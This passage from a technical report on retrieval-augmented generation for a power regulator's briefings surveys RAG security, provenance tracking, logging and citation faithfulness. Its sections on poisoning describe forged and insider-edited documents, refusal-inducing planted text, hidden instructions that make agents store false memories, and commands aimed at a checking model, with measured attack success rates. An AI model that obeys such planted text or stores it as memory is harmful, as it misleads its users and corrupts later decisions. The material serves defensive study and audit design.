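The two simple filters did almost nothing, and TrustRAG did best by a wide margin. Retrieval of the planted texts had an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.96 in these three attacks, which is possible only if they filled nearly all five places. That left little genuine evidence for TrustRAG to find, so most of its correct answers probably came from what GPT-4o mini had learned in training. An analyst asking about unpublished inspection reports could not expect the same result. The attacks were also far outside the conditions of RobustRAG's guarantee, which requires most of the retrieved passages to be genuine.

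Some defences worked much better against denial-of-service attacks, which plant text to make the system refuse to answer. One such attack succeeded 87% of the time with no defence, 1% of the time with AstuteRAG and never with InstructRAG. Models can disregard a baseless refusal more easily than a plausible falsehood.

Adding genuine documents helped as much as most of the defences. Zhang and colleagues added more texts containing the correct answers to each collection. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium expansion and 3% with a large one. CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and 20%. Much of the drop occurred because the new texts outranked the planted ones. The regulator cannot always use this approach, since it may have only one report on a given failure, but it could keep older reports that independently confirm a finding.

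### Checking a document's origin before indexing

Another approach is to keep forged documents out of the index. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposes this for government agencies, borrowing from the way software companies verify the origin of code. Each document carries a digital signature that identifies its publisher and shows whether anyone has changed the text since signing. The system rejects documents with missing or invalid signatures. It also gives each source a trust value τ between 0.1 and 1, and ranks passages by

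similarity × τ^α

where α controls how much trust matters. With α = 1, a public comment with similarity 0.90 and trust 0.3 scores 0.27, while an agency report with similarity 0.70 and trust 0.8 scores 0.56. This would push down many forgeries, along with an accurate warning from a member of the public.

Signatures cannot stop an insider with a valid key, such as a contractor authorised to upload inspection reports. RAGShield therefore adds content checks, which flag a new document if it differs from an official one on the same subject, if few other documents support it, or if it lies far from existing documents on its topic. A genuine correction could trigger the same flags.

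Patil tested the system with 63 attack documents, 200 questions and a collection of 500 passages. Signature checks alone stopped all the outside attacks but had no effect on insider attacks, which succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, as often as with no defence. No attack succeeded against signature and content checks together, or against content checks alone, so the test doesn't show that signatures add any protection beyond the content checks.

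The test was also easy. Attacks succeeded only 8% to 13% of the time with no defence, and RAGShield scored perfectly at every setting Patil tried for its main thresholds. Patil used a tiny collection and simulated the signatures and rival defences.

Patil also gives a formula that caps the attack success rate at (1 − p) times its undefended value, where p is the share of documents with valid signatures. The formula assumes that risk is proportional to the share of unsigned documents, but retrieval depends on how documents rank for a given question. If 99% of the regulator's reports were signed and the forged report was among the other 1%, a question about Northgate could still retrieve it every time.

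RAGShield sometimes failed when an insider edited existing documents instead of adding new ones. Patil changed one number in each of 20 documents, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. The content checks examine only new documents, and the edits barely changed the embeddings (the average similarity between old and new versions was 0.9964). Patil suggests storing a hash of each document, a short code computed from its text, so that the system could detect edits by recomputing it. A report that was false when its author signed it would still pass this check.

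## What follows from having no memory beyond the context window

A regulator may learn only months later that a briefing relied on a false report, and then has to decide which conclusions to withdraw. The pipeline that wrote the briefing usually keeps no record that would help with that decision, because its only working memory was the context window.

### What exists during a run

The generator computes each new token from its weights, the prompt (including the retrieved passages) and the text it has generated so far. Most of this is discarded when the run ends.

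| Part of the run | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged, with no trace of the question |
| Document index | Unchanged |
| Prompt, including the choice of passages | Nothing, unless the surrounding software saves a copy |
| Attention weights and other internal values | Nothing, in most systems |
| Answer | Whatever the user or the software keeps |

The passages are still in the index, but the index has no record that the retriever chose them for this briefing. Engineers call a system with no memory beyond its context window stateless. A chat assistant seems to remember earlier messages because its software resends them with each new one.

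If the analyst asks a week later why the briefing gave moisture as the cause, the generator will write an explanation from whatever the new prompt contains. The explanation may be plausible, but it is a new inference and may include reasons that did not affect the original answer.

### Forty reports and one retraction

Suppose the analyst selects forty reports, each about one failure in 2025. A model summarises them five at a time into eight notes, and a second call writes the briefing from the notes alone. Later, a laboratory admits that it mixed up the oil samples behind report 17, which blamed moisture, and the inspector retracts the report. Finding the affected conclusions takes links like these:

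| Item | Text | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Note 4, first sentence | Moisture caused three of these five failures | Reports 16, 17 and 20 |
| Note 4, second sentence | Missed servicing caused the other two | Reports 18 and 19 |
| Conclusion A | Moisture was the most common cause, with 13 failures against 12 for missed servicing | Every sentence in the notes that counts either cause |
| Conclusion B | Missed servicing caused 12 failures | Every sentence in the notes that counts missed servicing |
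| Recommendation C | Test the oil in all K-40 transformers before changing the service schedule | Conclusion A |

A program can follow these links from report 17 to the first sentence of note 4, then to conclusion A and recommendation C. Without report 17, the two causes are tied at 12, so the evidence no longer supports A or the recommendation based on it. B does not depend on report 17 and can be kept.

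Coarser links are less useful. If the software records only that note 4 came from reports 16 to 20 and that the briefing came from notes 1 to 8, every line of the briefing appears to depend on report 17. With no links, the analyst must either reread the forty reports or leave the briefing as it is.

The text of the briefing cannot replace the links, because summarising has removed the report numbers. Note 4 counts three reports without naming them, and the briefing adds up the counts from all the notes. Searching either text for "report 17" finds nothing, and nobody can work out from the total of 13 which reports it includes. The model could carry the report numbers forward, but conclusion A would then need a list of 25, the kind of detail a summary is supposed to leave out.

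Truncation loses links to sources. If the notes are too long for the prompt, a program may cut off the end of the last one, along with any sources listed there. It may even drop note 8 entirely, and the briefing would then describe 35 reports as if they were 40.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) measured how often answers were lost before reaching the prompt, over 56 runs of a small pipeline with the same 500 questions each time. Cutting documents into 80-token passages and discarding very short leftovers made 23 questions unanswerable before any search took place, compared with only three for 140-token passages. When the system retrieved five passages, it found the right source for 83.4% of questions, but the answer reached the prompt for only 79.6%.

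Retrieving five passages instead of three also made the answers worse, lowering the F1 score from 0.540 to 0.426. Muthyam suggests that the longer prompts overloaded the generator or exceeded its limit of 512 tokens. The question came after the passages, so cutting off the end of an overlong prompt would have removed the question first. The generator, FLAN-T5 base, is small and old, and current models accept far longer prompts, but any pipeline with a fixed limit can lose text this way.

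### Storing the reason for each belief

Programs that keep such links are much older than language models. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores a justification for each belief, meaning the other beliefs that support it. A belief can have several justifications, and in simplified form the rule is:

b is "in" if at least one justification of b has all its members "in"

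Removing report 17 also removes the first sentence of note 4, conclusion A and recommendation C. Recommendation C stays if it has a second justification, such as a recall notice from the manufacturer. Some versions also store every set of starting assumptions that would be enough to support a belief. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) uses these sets to show analysts what a conclusion depends on and what would change if a source proved wrong.

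A truth maintenance system works alongside an inference engine that draws the conclusions, so it can record each step as the engine takes it. A language model produces no such record as it writes. It can list its sources if prompted, but the list is also generated text and may be incomplete or wrong.

The rule also fits the briefing imperfectly. Conclusion A compares counts, so losing one report would not have mattered if moisture had led by ten. Marking A as "needs checking" would be more accurate than marking it as false.

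Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to the memory of AI agents and include a label of this kind. Their system also keeps the text of outdated records, because an outdated record can be the right answer to a question about the past. In a test with 300 questions, switching off the step that follows links raised wrong answers from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the links, so the test does not show whether a system can recover them from ordinary text.

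Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested that harder step with simulated software releases. In a typical case, an assistant verifies a software library and stores the result. Many sessions later, the user mentions that a signing key is no longer valid, without naming the library that depends on it, and then asks the assistant to publish the library. Every stored result was correct when the assistant recorded it.

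When its memory stored separate facts, the assistant published 62% of the items that depended on something that had failed. The rate was 55% when the failure was one link away and 71% when it was three or more links away. The rate was still 25% when the models that write and read the memory could see all of it, so a longer context window would only partly solve the problem.

The Tether method has the model record what each verdict depends on while that information is still in its context window. Before each later request, a program checks these dependencies and withdraws any verdict whose support has failed. This lowered the rate from 62% to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Cancelling all stored verdicts after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

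The result depended on recording the links. When users mentioned a dependency two sessions after the verdict, the rate with Tether rose to 22.1%. In the test that varied this timing, the assistant published 1 of 370 failing items when all the links were present and 40 of 81 when at least one was missing. For the briefing, this suggests recording the use of report 17 while the model writes note 4, instead of trying to reconstruct it after the retraction. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also draws on Doyle to argue that agents should keep the source, version and reason behind each claim.

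### Why running the question again may not help

The regulator could produce a new briefing without report 17, which would be useful but would not show which statements in the old briefing depended on the report. People may already have acted on those statements. To identify them, the regulator would have to reproduce the original run, but the index, the embedding model, the generator and the random sampling may all have changed.

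Search can return the same results every time, even with approximate indexes, which are often built using random choices that could make results vary. Wang and Tallent (2025) tested this in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* with a framework called ReproRAG. They fixed the random seeds, reused the same stored embeddings, and built and searched each index five times. Every run returned the same documents in the same order, even when the collection was spread over four machines. Three embedding models also produced identical vectors each time they processed the same text, with or without fixed seeds.

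Results changed when the researchers altered the collection or the embedding model. The table shows how much of the top 50 stayed the same.

| Change | Results in common |
|---|---|
| None (five runs with fixed seeds) | 100% |
| About 1,980 documents added to 7,920 | 79% to 81%, in the same relative order |
| A different embedding model | 43% to 54% |

The added documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection and displaced about 20% of the results, as expected if they were as relevant as the old ones. The effect varied by question, and with one type of index the share of original results that remained ranged from 64% to 92%. A few weeks of new inspection reports might therefore barely change most searches, but two new reports on Northgate could displace the passage the original answer depended on.

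Smaller technical changes can also alter the ranking of passages. Computing embeddings in BF16, a less precise number format, moved the vectors by about 0.0063. If the vectors for the question and a passage, both of length 1, each move that far, their similarity score can change by up to 0.0126. Two passages could then swap places if their scores were within about 0.025 of each other. In the regulator's example, the scores of the reports on service intervals and oil tests differed by 0.016.

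ReproRAG does not test the generator, which is harder to control when another company runs it. Wang and colleagues warn in their data release that a hosted model can change without changing its name, so repeating a call may give a different output even with random sampling off. They published a saved copy of every model call behind their results, which lets others replay the experiment without running the models.

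Sampling adds more variation. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best Twitch streamers were, giving it the same six web pages each time, and got ten different answers. That question has no single correct answer. In Buskila's medical test, which was multiple-choice, models almost always repeated their answers. A briefing is probably closer to the streamer question, because the model must choose what to include.

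Muthyam's stability test is weak evidence about how much answers vary across ordinary reruns. The standard deviation of the F1 score across three random seeds was only about 0.01, with averages of 0.456 and 0.491 for the two main settings. But the generator did no random sampling. The seeds determined which retrieved passages the test replaced with random ones, at a rate of 20%. The scores are also averages over 500 questions, and a stable average can hide changes in the answer to the one question the analyst is rerunning.

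Even a rerun that reaches the same conclusion may have used different passages, so only a record saved during the original run, with the right fields, can show what the model received.

### When forgetting is an advantage

Statelessness also limits the damage from an attack. If a forged report misleads one run, the next run starts without it unless the retriever selects it again, and deleting it from the index keeps it out of future searches. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), the security specialist David Kasabji explains that the effect of a malicious instruction typically disappears when the conversation ends. But in an assistant with persistent memory, a false note can resurface weeks later in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker.

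In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether text hidden in a document could make six models store false memories about a user, such as a preference for a certain brand. When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false memories about preferences, beliefs and conversational behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories meant to change how the assistant used tools, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

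The false memories mattered mainly when the user later raised a related subject. In those cases, a separate model that selected relevant memories retrieved them 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% when the subject was unrelated. The full attack, which required a false memory to be stored, retrieved and used, succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related tasks involving tools.

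Stronger instructions not to store such memories helped, but not reliably. One set of instructions reduced the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored them from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised it to 64.6%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents that store and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

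The design of the memory matters as well. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed one malicious instruction in the first of a series of tasks and tracked it in five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. An optimised instruction is one that another model revised to work against the memory system being tested.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimised instruction |
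|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti (graph of relations) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so the differences between them arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, often kept the full text but returned only short facts that omitted the instruction.

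These rates probably overstate the risk to an established assistant, because the memories started empty. When the researchers first filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from four domains, the instruction affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. With Memora, however, it still took effect at least once in 45% of runs.

Cleaning a poisoned memory raises the same problem as retracting report 17. When an agent acts on a false memory, it may store a new note about what it did that preserves the instruction. In A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved an optimised instruction retrieved at least one such derived copy, so deleting the original note would not have been enough. Searching for the attacker's words may also miss the copies, because the software that writes memories may summarise or rewrite what it stores (*Transferable End-to-End Optimization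 for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, 2026).

The regulator can keep some of the benefits of both designs by storing its record of sources where the generator does not read it as evidence. An analyst could then trace a conclusion months later without giving a forged passage another route into the prompt. Tether works partly this way, because the agent never sees the links that a program uses to withdraw verdicts.

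### When answers return to the collection

A stateless pipeline can acquire a form of memory by accident. If the analyst saves the briefing in a shared folder that the system indexes overnight, the system may retrieve it for the next question. Conclusion A would then remain in the collection even after report 17 is gone, and would look like a separate source that agreed with the remaining reports on moisture. *SoK* describes a similar process within a single agentic run, where a false intermediate claim becomes context for later steps and reinforces itself.

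Druck and Smith simulated the longer cycle with 1,019 questions. In one version, a model answered each question ten times from web pages, then expanded one answer into an article, which replaced one of the original pages. This repeated for up to 20 rounds. Across all versions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in "collapse", where the model gave essentially the same answer every time. A single self-written article could start a collapse, because the model cited its own articles disproportionately often, even after the researchers allowed for differences in quality.

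The answers also changed, and by the fifth round of the Twitch example, all ten named the same streamers. One who had appeared in half the original answers was now in all of them, while another who had appeared often was gone. Different runs ended with different lists, so which names survived depended heavily on chance. Collapse would probably be less common in an inspection archive, because the simulations left out factual questions with one correct answer and added no new human-written pages.

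An operator might not notice this from accuracy tests. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) gradually added 20 AI-written articles to the ten web pages collected for each of 1,000 questions. When the articles made up 67% of the documents, they filled about 81% of the top ten results from BM25, but answer accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 67.7%. The articles were based on the original pages, so they were not independent evidence, but they were correct more often than those pages (66.8% against 51.7%), which helps explain the stable accuracy.

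Saving answers can also be useful. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) adds an answer to the collection only if its sources support it, its citations check out and it contains something new. The system added 140 documents, compared with 500 without these checks, and its coverage was 40.6%, about twice that of a standard pipeline. Such checks compare an answer with its sources at the time of saving, so they would have accepted the briefing while report 17 was still valid. To remove the briefing after the retraction, the system would also need to store its link to the report.

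## What a log of outputs records and omits

How much an investigator can reconstruct about a conclusion depends on what the software saved while the pipeline ran. The simplest log keeps only the answers. Fuller logs also keep the citations, the whole prompt, or a trace of every stage.

### Four levels of record

Suppose a briefing gave the wrong cause for the Northgate failure, and an investigator at the regulator wants to know why. The analyst may have worded the question badly, someone may have planted a forged report, or someone may have altered a passage after the retriever returned it. The table lists what the investigator could establish from each record.

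| Record | Reworded question | Planted document | Passage altered after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Whether two answers differ | Whether the answer repeats a claim now known to be false | Whether the answer makes a claim that no report supports |
| Answer with citations | Whether the answers cite different documents | Whether the answer cites the planted document | Whether the answer disagrees with the document it cites |
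| Full prompt with the retrieved passages | Which passages the generator received for each wording | Which answers had the planted passage in their prompt | Whether the text in the prompt differs from the text now in the index |
| Trace of every stage, with index, model and document versions | Where the two runs diverged, and how close the scores were | When the document entered the index, how highly it ranked, and every run that retrieved it | Between which stages the text changed |

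In the earlier example of a reworded question, one wording retrieved the report on service intervals and the other retrieved the report on oil tests. An investigator with only the two answers might attribute the difference to random sampling, which also makes reruns differ. The saved prompts would show that the evidence had changed. Only a trace would also include the passage that narrowly missed the cutoff, with a score of 0.890 against 0.894. It would also contain the rewriter's version of the question.

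Citations are weak evidence of whether a planted document affected an answer, because a model may rely on a passage without citing it. A saved prompt proves that the generator received the passage, but not that the passage changed the answer.

Version numbers are the most important record for investigating an altered passage. If the text in a saved prompt differs from the current text in the index, someone may have tampered with it, or an inspector may have corrected the report since. The investigator can tell which happened only by comparing the prompt with the version the index held at the time.

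### Why correct and incorrect answers both hide faults

Naveed and colleagues examined 1,500 ordinary runs, which give an idea of how much an output log misses. Of the 551 runs with a faulty stage, 202 still gave a correct answer. Of the 357 runs with a wrong answer, 252 had a fault before the generator.

A reviewer who reads only the answers would count the 202 correct ones as successes, although the same fault could make the next answer wrong. In the other 252 runs, the reviewer might notice the error but would have little idea where it began, because the generator writes every answer and so every fault appears in its text. An output log would therefore omit either the fault or its origin in 454 runs, or 30% of the total.

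In one of the paper's examples, an employee asks a company chatbot how many days of parental leave new staff get, and the chatbot replies that the documents do not contain this information. This reply leads the developer to suspect the retriever, but the stage logs show that the generator received a passage giving the number of days and did not use it. If the retriever had missed the passage, the same reply would have been accurate about the documents the generator received.

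### How RAGLog locates a fault

In November 2026, Naveed and colleagues released RAGLog, a tool that looks for faulty stages without knowing the correct answer:

1. A proxy, a program that sits between the pipeline and the outside services it calls, copies every request and response.
2. RAGLog assigns each call to one of the five stages, mostly by fixed rules, and arranges the calls in a common format with one record per question.
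3. Three kinds of check measure each stage. Rules look for names, numbers and dates that the rewriter dropped or added. A small embedding model measures how similar the texts at different stages are. A language model, by default Claude Haiku 5.5, reads the run and rates how likely various faults are.
4. For each stage, a trained classifier combines the measurements from the whole run into a probability that the stage is faulty.

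In one check, the language model lists the information that the question needs, then looks for each piece at each stage of the pipeline. The Northgate question needs the seal defect and the transformer's model. If no retrieved passage gives the transformer's model, the retriever is probably at fault. If only a passage that the reranker discarded gives it, the reranker is probably at fault. If the prompt includes it but the answer leaves it out, the generator is probably at fault.

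The classifier for each stage averages the probabilities from three standard methods:

p = ⅓ p_LR + ½ p_GB + ⅙ p_ET

The methods are logistic regression (LR), gradient-boosted trees (GB) and extremely randomised trees (ET). If LR gives 0.6, GB gives 0.8 and ET gives 0.3, the result is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.65. RAGLog flags the stage if the result reaches a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each stage using training runs.

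On the ordinary runs, 68% of the stages that RAGLog flagged were faulty (precision), and it flagged 78% of all faulty stages (recall), for an F1 score of 0.73. Two general coding agents working from the same logs scored 0.58 (Claude Code) and 0.52 (Codex), mainly because they missed more than half of the faulty stages. RAGLog's advantage was largest in the 202 runs where the answer was correct despite a fault. It identified a faulty stage in 144 of them, compared with 59 for Claude Code and 32 for Codex. Each analysis cost about half a cent and took about five seconds.

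RAGLog's F1 score fell to 0.67 when the researchers trained the classifiers on four pipelines and tested them on the fifth. An operator with a custom pipeline should expect a score closer to this, possibly lower, because the training and test runs used the same three datasets and similar settings. RAGLog also does not support agentic pipelines.

False alarms could outnumber true ones in a pipeline that rarely fails. RAGLog flagged 84% of faulty runs and 13.6% of fault-free ones. If 50 of every 1,000 runs were faulty, it would raise about 42 true alarms and 129 false ones.

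The scores also depend on labels that language models assigned. Two models judged every stage using reference answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The two judges agreed on 94% of decisions, but nobody checked the test labels by hand. Some of RAGLog's apparent errors may therefore be labeling errors, and some of its apparent successes may be mistakes it shares with the judges.

### Faults introduced on purpose

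Naveed and colleagues also introduced an error into one stage of the pipeline in each of 480 runs, using questions that the pipeline had originally handled without a fault. RAGLog scored 0.84 on these runs, close to Codex (0.82) and Claude Code (0.80). Some of the errors, such as a wrong year in a rewritten question, are easy to see in a log, which may explain why the agents did so much better here.

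| Stage disturbed | Runs | Fault confirmed by the judges | Wrong answers among confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 60 | 60 | 17 |
| Embedder | 150 | 150 | 19 |
| Retriever | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Reranker | 60 | 29 | 26 |
| Generator | 150 | 33 | 17 |

Losing the evidence nearly always made the answer wrong, but a bad search query often did not. Misspelling the key name in the text sent to the embedder led to a wrong answer in only 3 of 74 runs. The risk for the regulator is probably higher, because each test collection had at most 200 documents, which left few wrong ones for a search with a misspelled name to find.

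Most attempts to distract the generator with passages about similar subjects failed. The true rate of confirmed faults is lower than the table's rate, because the researchers chose the 480 runs from a pool of 634 and gave priority to those with a confirmed fault. The judges confirmed a fault in 54% of the whole pool, compared with 67% of the chosen runs.

### Why finding faults is not finding attacks

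Naveed and colleagues call a stage faulty when its output is wrong for the input it received. Poisoned input can therefore lead to a wrong briefing even when no stage is faulty. Suppose a forged report falsely attributes the Northgate failure to lightning. The embedder represents the question accurately, the retriever returns a highly relevant passage from the report, the reranker keeps it, and the generator accurately repeats the false explanation in the briefing.

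RAGLog would probably pass such a run, because its language model checks the answer against the supplied passages, not the facts. If a genuine passage in the same prompt gave a different cause, RAGLog might flag the generator because of the contradiction. The researchers tested only faults, not attacks, so how often this would happen is unknown. Even without an attacker, the judges found no faulty stage in 8 of the 357 runs with wrong answers.

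The checking model is also exposed to the attack it is meant to help investigate, because it reads the retrieved passages. A command planted in them could target its verdict as well as the generator's answer.

Tampering after retrieval could escape notice for a different reason. Two of the five pipelines, RAGFlow and Quivr, run their searches internally, so the proxy has no retriever call to copy. For these two, RAGLog records the reranker's input as the retriever's output. If someone altered a passage between retrieval and reranking, the log would wrongly show the altered text as what the retriever returned.

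Stage logs become much more useful once an investigator has reason to suspect a particular document. If the regulator learns that a report is forged, it can search the logs for every run that retrieved that report. The suspicion usually has to come from outside the logs, for example from an inspector who denies having written the report.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and monitor its use. The text does not mention prompts, retrieved passages or document versions. A provider could therefore argue that a fairly minimal log is enough, but the Article also requires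 traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which might justify requiring more detailed logs from a system that answers from documents.

The AI Act lists specific fields to log only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the version of the database. For RAG, the equivalent fields would be the time of the run, the index, the question with its retrieved passages, and the analyst who checked the answer.

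None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Providers' separate duty to keep the logs, in Article 19, also takes effect for Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement*.

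High-risk systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The regulator's briefing tool would probably not count as high-risk. Annex III covers safety components used in supplying electricity, but under the 2026 amendment, a tool intended solely for user assistance or service efficiency does not perform a safety function. A pipeline that screened job applicants or assessed benefit claims would be much more likely to fall under Article 12, even with identical software.

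### Security guidance and tracing standards

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published guidance specifically for RAG on 17 November 2026. *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)* covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of these systems, and how they access, select and use outside sources. The agency notes that attackers have already used some of the published attacks on RAG components.

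ANSSI (2025) gives some detail on monitoring in an annex to its crisis exercise of 11 February 2025. It treats continuous, real-time monitoring as essential and bases it on a complete inventory of components, including any RAG systems. It advises operators to look for anomalies in data flows, the models' access rights and the history of the models' outputs. An output history alone would leave most of the table's questions unanswered, but records of data flows could answer many of them if they included the text.

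OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. Each operation produces a "span", and the spans from one run form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define fields for calls to language models, embedding models and retrievers. They include the exact model name, the sampling settings and the number of tokens. By default, the conventions leave out the instructions, the prompt and the answer. The search query and the retrieved documents are also optional.

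A default trace can therefore contain less useful evidence than an output log. It would show that the generator received 3,000 tokens and produced 400, but not their text. RAGLog can import OpenTelemetry traces, but its checks require the text of the question, passages and answer.

An operator can switch on the optional fields, but some gaps would remain. The conventions recommend recording at least an identifier and a score for each retrieved document. With these, an investigator could find every run that retrieved report 17, but could not tell whether someone had altered its text. The conventions also have no standard field for the version of the index or document, and no separate operation for reranking, so an operator would have to add these. The fields may change, because the conventions are still at the "Development" stage and, according to the notice on OpenTelemetry's *Generative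 AI semantic conventions* page, have moved to a new repository.

### The cost of storage

Logging a simple pipeline should take little storage. A 100-word passage takes about 600 bytes. If the retriever returns 50 passages and the prompt and answer add another 6,000 bytes, each run produces about 36 KB of text. At 1,000 questions a day, that is about 13 GB a year.

More complex designs need much more log space. Korn typically gave the recursive system about 2,600 passages per question. Copying them all into the log would take about 1.6 MB per question, or 570 GB a year at the same rate. Raw call logs are also large because they include embedding vectors. Claude Code used about 318,000 input tokens per question to analyse them, while RAGLog used between 22,000 and 40,000.

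The regulator could save space by storing each version of a passage once and having the traces refer to it. All 160,000 of its passages would take up about 96 MB. But the regulator would then have to keep the old versions. If someone deletes report 17 after the retraction, any traces that refer to it will point to nothing, so a copy has to remain in an archive that the retriever cannot search.

### Confidential text in logs

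A full trace stores a second copy of confidential text. An inspection report may name staff or describe weaknesses in a substation, and the analyst's question may reveal an investigation that is not yet public. If every engineer who maintains the pipeline can read the traces, the access limits on the original reports offer little protection.

OpenTelemetry does not record content by default, citing these risks and storage costs. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. An engineer could then see that a search was slow without seeing what the analyst asked. OpenTelemetry has not yet standardized the format of these references, so tools from different vendors may not be able to follow them.

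Analysing the logs can expose the text again. RAGLog's default settings send questions, passages and answers to a hosted language model, which may belong to a company that wasn't involved in the original run. The regulator would need to approve that transfer as well as the pipeline.

### Protecting the record from alteration

An attacker who can plant or alter evidence may also try to change the log. One common protection is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

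hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, and H is the hash function. If someone edits record 40, h₄₀ and the later hashes that depend on it no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole file could recompute all the hashes or delete the most recent records. To prevent this, the regulator could regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that the pipeline's administrators cannot change.

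A hash chain protects a record only after the software has written it. The proxy that collects RAGLog's data can also modify the traffic, which is how Naveed and colleagues introduced most of their faults. The logs of those runs contained the modified calls, with no sign that anything had changed. A compromised proxy could likewise alter a passage, record the altered text as genuine and leave the chain intact.

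Tampering would be harder to hide if the text were recorded at two independent points. The index could store a hash of each passage, and the program that assembles the prompt could compute the hash again just before passing it to the generator. A mismatch would expose the kind of tampering that Fasolino simulated, even if the log in between looked normal. Pipelines that shorten or summarise passages before adding them to the prompt would have to log that step separately, because legitimate edits also change the hash.

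## Tracing a conclusion back to its sources

Even a complete log shows only which passages the generator received, not which of them led to a particular sentence in the answer. To find that out, an investigator can look at the model's citations or run further tests on the model.

### Support, reliance and truth

A citation raises three questions: whether the passage supports the claim, whether the model relied on the passage to write the claim, and whether the passage is true. The answers can differ, as in these cases from the regulator's briefing.

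| What happened | Supports the claim | Model relied on it | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model took the cause of a failure from a genuine report and cited it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model knew from training that moisture weakens insulation, and cited a report that happens to mention it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model misread "14 failures" in a genuine report as "74 failures" | No | Yes | Yes |
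| A forged report blamed lightning, and the model repeated the claim | Yes | Yes | No |

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from its training and then cites a document that agrees. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a supporting document. The output would look exactly the same if the model had taken the answer from that document. A model that chooses citations only by matching words might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife.

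The difference matters when someone retracts a source. If the regulator withdraws the report on insulation, readers would infer from the citation that the claim has lost its basis, but the model would have written the claim without the report.

Studies use the term "faithfulness" inconsistently. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Many other studies use the term for support alone, so a high faithfulness score may not be evidence that the model relied on the document. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Those documents can support the answer, but citing them doesn't show what the model used to write it.

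### Measuring misplaced and excess citations

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages per question. The researchers took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for that phrase.

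| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A phrase with no facts around it is not evidence for anything, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words. The 57% measures how often one model accepted a phrase planted in a tempting place, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model may also have used the planted phrase when it wrote the answer. The citation would then be poor support for the answer but would correctly show what the model relied on. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the extra phrase does not change how the model reaches its answer.

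Models can also cite too much. Akarsu and Özdemir (2026), in *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences*, compared five pipelines on 1,132 aerospace requirements, using GPT-5.4 as the generator. The requirements refer to one another, so some questions can be answered only by following several links. One pipeline, which they call GraphRAG, retrieves requirements and then adds others up to two links away. (It does not use the community summaries of Edge and colleagues' system.)

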